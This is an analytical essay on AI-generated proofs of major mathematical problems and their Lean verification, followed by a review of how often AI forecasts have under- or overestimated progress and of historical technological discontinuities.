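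A more worrying mistake would make the theorem too easy. A careless version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which every even number *that is the sum of two primes* is the sum of two primes, would have a one-line proof. Experts can usually catch this in a short statement built from Mathlib, the library of definitions that Lean users share and check. But Mathlib doesn't yet define everything, and stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, takes over 10,000 extra lines in one Lean version.

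A Lean proof therefore has to pass four checks: the formal statement must match the real problem, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and independent checkers must accept the proof without extra assumptions. Software does nearly all of the last three checks, but people have to do the first. They also have to compare the code with the written paper, because Lean checks only the code.

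Outsiders may lack the hardware to compile a proof's code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic then lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check that outsiders can run only on the developer's hardware is less independent than one they can run on their own.

### The Riemann hypothesis

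The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input for which it returns zero has a real part of ½. If he was right, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their predicted average spacing. On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a note saying he and Claude had found a proof.

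Press accounts disagree about who has checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* called the proof unverified, which was correct when published. A few days later, Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code states the hypothesis correctly. This was wrong by then, because the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November.

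By their account, the people checking the proof took Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and put it in a separate file. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof-checking programs accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. These programs ran on an inert export of the proof, which any malicious code in the original files couldn't reach.

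Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own record of the checks. All 175,187 modules passed, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge also claimed the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis. According to the same article, the verified version covers Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader families for which mathematicians also use the hypothesis's name.

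The proof is therefore about as certain as a computer check can make it. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%. But very few people understand the proof, and Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered all of it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of Chicago defended the release and said work on the hypothesis could now begin. Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation.

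Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are working through a possible second proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, humans were closer to proving this theorem than most people thought, and the 2026 proof is somewhat weaker evidence of a sudden change in AI.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that Clay has since moved it to "Active problems", a category for claims under review. But the HeadTopics piece is a digest of another outlet's article and attributes the proof to the wrong mathematician, so the change needs a better source.

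### The two Navier–Stokes claims

On 11 September Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" by OpenAI's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's rules allow the outside force that the proof relies on. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

In a study published on 6 October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

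If OpenAI is right, Lean has checked only one of the two proofs, and it is not the one in the paper, which has had only whatever human reading it has received. The theorem is safe either way, provided the formal statement is correct. But someone who studies the paper to learn why fluids break down would be relying on an argument that no computer has verified. OpenAI's reply also suggests that the company did not know exactly what its agents had produced.

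Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge claim a stronger result in their paper of 20 November: a fluid that starts out smooth can break down with no outside force acting on it. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they said they would release later, and outsiders could not fully check the result without it. Alpöge's success with Riemann is a reason to take the claim seriously, but late-November reports mention no outside check.

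### The October releases

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (Understanding AI counts 706 results) are the hardest claim to summarise, because nobody has reviewed them all. The company has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. That is a small share of the more than 400 papers without Lean code, but there may be other errors that nobody has noticed.

Of the roughly 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Xena calls the corollary impressive in itself and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything. Still, a reader who assumed that every result with Lean code had been verified would have been wrong about 13% of the time for this reason alone.

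On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results, including what it says is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction, and mathematicians had already settled it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI released the proof for experts to study, but none seems to have given a verdict.

Much more is known about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, built from clauses of three, can be made true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis states that some constant c > 0 exists such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch,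 the main factor in OpenAI's running time is:

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c, and the hypothesis fails. The fraction shrinks very slowly, though, and is still about 0.97 for a million variables (using base-2 logarithms), before counting the constant hidden in the O. The result matters a great deal to theorists, but it won't make computers run faster in practice.

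Anthropic released its own disproof on the same day. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions of the argument, which is good evidence for it because simplifying a proof requires understanding it. The Computational Complexity post called the hypothesis "toast", although its author had not verified the proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, are conducting the formal review. Experts had not given a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

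### Yang–Mills and the problem of the right statement

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium Problem requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a panel of five physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and the panel kept the proof private while checking it.

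On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of code. Mint reports that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Their verdict therefore rested on Lean's check of the logic and their own check of the definitions and problem statements.

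Checking the statement was much harder than for Riemann, because the committee had no vetted definition like the one in Mathlib. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it built on.

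Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, still thinks the announcement was misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that Clay's official description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. A weak-existence proof shows that some of the approximations in a sequence must converge to a limit, but not that the limit is unique or behaves as it should. Woit says this is what OpenAI has done. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* also reports that OpenAI's paper does not establish that the theory's limit in infinite space is unique.

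The dispute seems to be about whether the proof establishes enough about that limit, and the committee's tests don't obviously settle it. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's description, called the proof a "very important milestone". A forecaster can reasonably count it as a verified existence theorem, but not yet as half of a Millennium Problem. OpenAI's related claim to have proved the existence of a "completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, deserves less credence. The committee released that material without endorsing it, and Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of the model.

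### Disputes over provenance and secrecy

The night before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress the previous week and then used the same method on the full problem. He also asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in Codex, its coding tool.

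OpenAI denied this. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company had not used their prompts, models or proof, and that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI found its solution independently. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's full solution uses a method similar to the pair's, and that Bubeck dated it to the weekend after the news had allegedly reached the company. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed that method, so OpenAI's agents could have found it without seeing anyone's drafts. Outsiders can't inspect the company's investigation, and Alpöge works for OpenAI's main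 competitor.

The answer would change what the theorem shows about AI, though not the theorem itself. Learning that a rival is close to a solution by a particular method is a valuable hint, even if nobody copies a line. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work. Woit writes in *Getting Access* that he heard a physics workshop held some "academics only" panels because participants feared that the labs would exploit their ideas.

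Mathematicians have also argued about secrecy. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, they complained that the labs were publishing nearly impenetrable papers and withholding details. The Yang–Mills committee defended its delay by noting that it had caught the weak formal theorem before release. Woit replied that OpenAI had already publicised its claims, so the delay mainly protected them from criticism. Both points seem right, and OpenAI could have addressed both by waiting to announce the result until the check was complete. The committee now releases material as it arrives, marked as unassessed.

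### What a true theorem shows about the pace of progress

A correct proof establishes a minimum level of capability: some system could produce it with some budget and some human help. Inferring more requires knowing about the failed attempts, the cost and how much humans contributed, and the companies have published little about these. The Navier–Stokes run is a partial exception, since OpenAI put its cost in the millions of dollars (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*).

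The 722 manuscripts don't show how often OpenAI's model succeeds. If it solved half the problems it tried, it needed about 1,400 attempts. If it solved 2.5%, the rate of Google DeepMind's agent on Erdős problems in May, it needed about 29,000. At $300 an attempt, that would cost around $9 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. The manuscripts would look the same in both cases, but the model would be twenty times as reliable in the first. The same uncertainty applies to the unit distance result, which came from a test on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*.

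The number of theorems is also a poor measure of the rate of progress, because a company that spends ten times as much on the same model may get ten times as many results. But spending alone can't explain every result. If each attempt at a problem had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would still have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of solving it. Solving a very hard problem therefore shows that the chance per attempt is no longer negligible, but it doesn't show when that changed.

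Dated failures would help most in separating progress from spending. If a lab had spent $5 million on a problem in March and failed, then succeeded in November on the same budget, progress would explain the difference. The public record contains at least one rough comparison. In early September, OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium Problem and announced a solution to only one. Ten weeks later, Alpöge and Claude had resolved the Riemann hypothesis. But that effort involved a different company and model, far more time, and an expert human guide, so progress alone may not explain the different result.

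That guide's contribution is hard to measure. Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and reached the breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced" him. This is his own account, and his announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used. His account is much better evidence that an expert with Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis than that Claude can do it alone.

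The theorems may also have required different kinds of ability. Tadeusz Balaban had laid out an approach to Yang–Mills in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. OpenAI's proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out a very long and technical plan, but weaker evidence that it can invent one. Witten knows of no such plan for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". An AI system that found one soon would have had to devise a plan itself, which the existence proof did not require.

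## How often has AI progress surprised forecasters, and in which direction?

Nobody can score Witten's guess that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", because he gave no date or probability. Several groups have collected AI forecasts with dates and probabilities, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to estimate roughly how often progress surprises forecasters. Progress on benchmarks has exceeded the forecasters' range much more often than it has fallen below it. On other questions, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

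### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the website Hypermind on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. The result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, was also far above their forecast range. Progress was slower than they predicted on only one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image recognition could withstand deliberate interference.

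Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was close on both. The Metaculus community did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but they badly underestimated MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt had already called their median of 72.5% too low, because he thought combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

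The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters tried to predict outcomes and to persuade each other. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results:

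| Result | Experts | Surprise | Superforecasters | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

Results on the three benchmarks mildly surprised the experts, and results on two of them clearly surprised the superforecasters. Both groups' forecasts were far too low for Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025 (official coordinators graded one of the two claims). Minerva's result seems to have surprised the superforecasters early in the tournament. In the first stage, they gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, and it passed that level in 2023.

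These forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general bias against technology can't explain their AI errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

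The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The group's median forecasts did better than individuals but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Neither rule would have predicted Minerva's jump from 7% to 50%.

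### The forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered the website AI Digest's survey about the coming year. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI timelines. In the table below, "gain against forecast" is the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

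| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Gain against forecast | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% | 86% |
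| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% | 73% |

The last column covers the respondents who also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If people are well calibrated, 80% of such intervals should contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% did, but only 65% did on the two questions about revenue and public opinion.

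Some of these figures make the forecasts look better or worse than they were. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3's high score, partway through the survey, and about 10% too high afterwards. Respondents seem to have expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later found 82 faulty problems that would have limited even a very good model to about 84%, so a forecast of 88% may have been above what the test allowed. Epoch AI had doubted that faults held the scores down, but it assumed an error rate of only 5 to 10%.

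The main benchmark miss was Cybench. Based on respondents' written reasons, Epoch AI suggests that many didn't extend the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The revenue miss was larger. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who started from $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

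Survey respondents also estimated the probability of three increases in OpenAI's own danger ratings, all of which happened. The median estimate was 60% for a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The good benchmark results don't prove that forecasters in general had learned from 2022, because the respondents were unusually bullish about AI, which may have been an advantage that year. Within the survey, however, respondents with timelines to 2030 or earlier scored no better than those with later ones.

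### Forecasts that were too fast

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a prize contest that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. He found no overall bias, but Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain that. When a forecast was too high, it was usually far too high, with the result falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

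Prieto also cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, from July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Both analyses end too early to provide much evidence about the period since ChatGPT.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a good test because it described very fast progress in very specific terms. In it, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates how fast AI actually progressed compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario's leading company reached a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, so on this measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

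Averaged over categories, the pace was about 65%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The AI Futures Project found large differences between the measures:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85% and a starting point of 72%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
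- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the forecast and 0.66 times the pace of another. The second version was on the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.
- AI sped up AI research much less than predicted.

The last of these partly reflects a corrected starting point. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had already been helping. Even 65% of the scenario's pace is very fast by most people's standards, so a result can easily be below *AI 2027* and above the median of an expert panel.

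Kokotajlo's record has errors in both directions. In 2021 he published a year-by-year prediction of AI up to 2026, much of which was right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise.

Public promises have been much less accurate. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel an estimate, counting only Waymo, that driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several more misses. Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would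 have AGI by the end of that year. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five famous predictions that have come due, the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold. The failures include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site is anonymous, and it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% isn't a success rate for forecasters in general.

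### The expert panel's record in 2026

One result has clearly surprised LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, so far. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so AI reached the score forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

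As a reader of that article points out, however, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty, and the more models take the same test, the more likely it is that one scores well by chance. The result still exceeded the forecast, but it is a smaller surprise than "almost five years early" suggests.

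In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from a starting point of 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The record can only go up, so the final result will very likely exceed both medians.

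Individual forecasters had the same experience. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and guessed over 100 hours instead. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement gave little evidence about which of her two forecasts was better.

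Progress in AI's own forecasting skill also came sooner than the panel expected. ForecastBench compares AI systems with a baseline set by a group of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from early 2026 for when AI would beat this baseline. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through past scores and predicted parity in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

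*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Institute said AI systems had probably reached parity. The trend line may therefore turn out to have been closer than the panel, but the panel's question was about beating humans, and that hasn't clearly happened. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional human forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

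The forecasts on Millennium Prize Problems are still open. LEAP's superforecasters and experts both gave a median of about 20% for 2030. Others had expected progress much too soon. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025, and none did.

### Counting the surprises

The table below combines the resolved forecasts from these studies, counting each group's forecast on each question once. A result is "inside" if the forecasters gave at least a 10% chance to a result that extreme. If a source gives only a median, a result is "inside" if the measure moved between two-thirds and one and a half times as far as the median implied.

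| Type of question | Forecasts | Above | Inside | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks and contests | 22 | 9 (41%) | 13 (59%) | 0 |
| OpenAI's danger ratings | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AI companies' revenue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public concern about AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Famous people's promises | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Climate technology, for comparison | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If forecasters were well calibrated, about 10% of results would fall above their 80% ranges and about 10% below. On benchmarks, about 40% of results have fallen above the range and none below it. Forecasters have therefore often underestimated progress, though most results were still within range.

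The table leaves out some results that would make progress look slower. It omits *AI 2027*, which gave no ranges, though its forecast for SWE-bench Verified would belong in the "below" column. It also omits two benchmarks on images and video from Steinhardt's contest, and results on one of them fell short of the forecast. Prieto's 69 questions are missing because he reports the bias by category rather than giving a count.

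The row for promises is skewed toward dates that were too early, because a promise that something will happen by 2025 isn't counted as wrong if it happens in 2023. People also remember bold promises and forget cautious ones, so the row mostly shows that bold dates from famous people deserve strong skepticism.

### How far to trust the benchmark count

People who write forecasting questions may prefer benchmarks whose scores are about to change, since a test on which every model scores zero for years makes a dull question and a saturated one has no room for improvement. This selection would explain why scores rose quickly, but not why forecasters failed to expect it, because they can see which benchmarks the organisers chose and raise their forecasts accordingly. Publishing reviews only of the benchmarks whose scores had changed would distort the count much more. The XPT report avoids that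 problem because it covers every question that had resolved.

How these questions resolve probably matters more. They usually resolve to the best score by any system, which rises with the number of companies and attempts as well as with the ability of a typical model. Companies also train for popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise SWE-bench scores. A score can therefore be more surprising than the underlying gain in general ability. Still, SWE-bench Verified was the benchmark on which the 2025 respondents were too optimistic, partly because they expected all this effort to raise scores.

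A more serious problem is that results on related benchmarks aren't independent. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH. If the four XPT results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If one underlying cause drove all four, so that Olympiad gold practically guaranteed the other three, the joint probability would be that of the gold alone, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results would still be surprising, but they would be much weaker evidence that the forecasters' whole picture of AI was wrong.

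MATH and MMLU account for 12 of the 22 benchmark forecasts in the table. Removing them hardly changes the share of results above the forecast range, which is 42% for those 12 and 40% for the other ten. Counting each study once is a stricter test. Benchmark progress was above the forecasts in Steinhardt's first contest, the XPT, the Metaculus tournament and LEAP's programming question. It was roughly as forecast in Steinhardt's own predictions and the 2025 survey, and below the forecast in *AI 2027*. Progress therefore beat the forecasts in four of the five studies with a clear direction. If studies were equally likely to err either way, at least four of five would underestimate progress about 19% of the time. This test ignores the size of the errors, and the largest, such as the one for Minerva, were underestimates. But the evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate benchmark progress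 comes from only a handful of separate observations.

Real-world questions also resolve differently from benchmark questions. A benchmark score is available the day a company publishes it, while a robotaxi service needs factories, permits and customers. Definitions can also change. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers in April 2025, so the survey question about it never resolved. Some indicators have little to do with AI. Prieto points out that the supercomputer ranking used in the Metaculus tournament mostly covers machines for numerical simulation, some of which lack the graphics chips AI runs on. Metaculus's overestimate of computing power may therefore be weak evidence about AI.

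Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation either, because revenue is a real-world measure and the 2025 respondents underestimated it by almost half. Revenue may respond faster than other measures because customers can subscribe to a better model immediately. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland compared AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, to explain why his 2.2% forecast for driverless ride-hailing trips in 2027 is far below the median LEAP expert's 7.3%.

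## How common are large jumps in technology and in AI?

A result can beat a forecast because progress jumped or because forecasters underestimated steady progress. Telling these apart requires comparing the result with the earlier trend as well as with the forecast. A discontinuity is a jump above that trend, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. The best-known collection of such jumps comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked for them in areas as varied as pyramids and superconductors to learn whether one is likely in AI.

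### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, gives a worked example. Suppose some measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, so the trend puts it at 610 today. A new invention takes it to 800. That is 190 above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. In general:

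size of the jump in years = (new value − value expected by now) / earlier yearly rate

For a measure that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses its logarithm. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the yearly rate is the average between the first and last points of the period the researchers judged relevant. The expected value keeps rising even when the measure doesn't, so a measure that stays flat for a century and then rises to its expected value all at once doesn't count as a jump.

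AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The second label matters because when data are noisy and there is only one point per century, a point will sometimes fall a hundred years ahead of the best-fitting curve by chance.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

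### What AI Impacts found

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology:

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| At least 100 years (large) | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) compares explosives by how much TNT would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, explosives doubled in effectiveness twice, from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT, which is eleven more doublings. At the old pace, those doublings would have taken about 5,600 years, and AI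 Impacts' fuller calculation gives about 7,000. However, nuclear weapons weren't clearly better than ordinary explosives per dollar.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest ocean liner. For the speed of carrying a military payload across, that was a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners if it could have crossed. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record until one had the range to cross, and then all of the improvement appeared at once. An AI benchmark score can jump in a similar way when a smoothly rising ability passes a threshold.

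Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and progress was so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the modern AI boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend. But that trend covered just two years of the contest, so we can tell little from it about how unusual AlexNet was.

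Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may explain part of the link, since the first results of a faster trend will look like a jump above the slower one. And with 88 jumps spread over 20 trends, many may have led to no lasting change.

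### Why these figures are an upper bound

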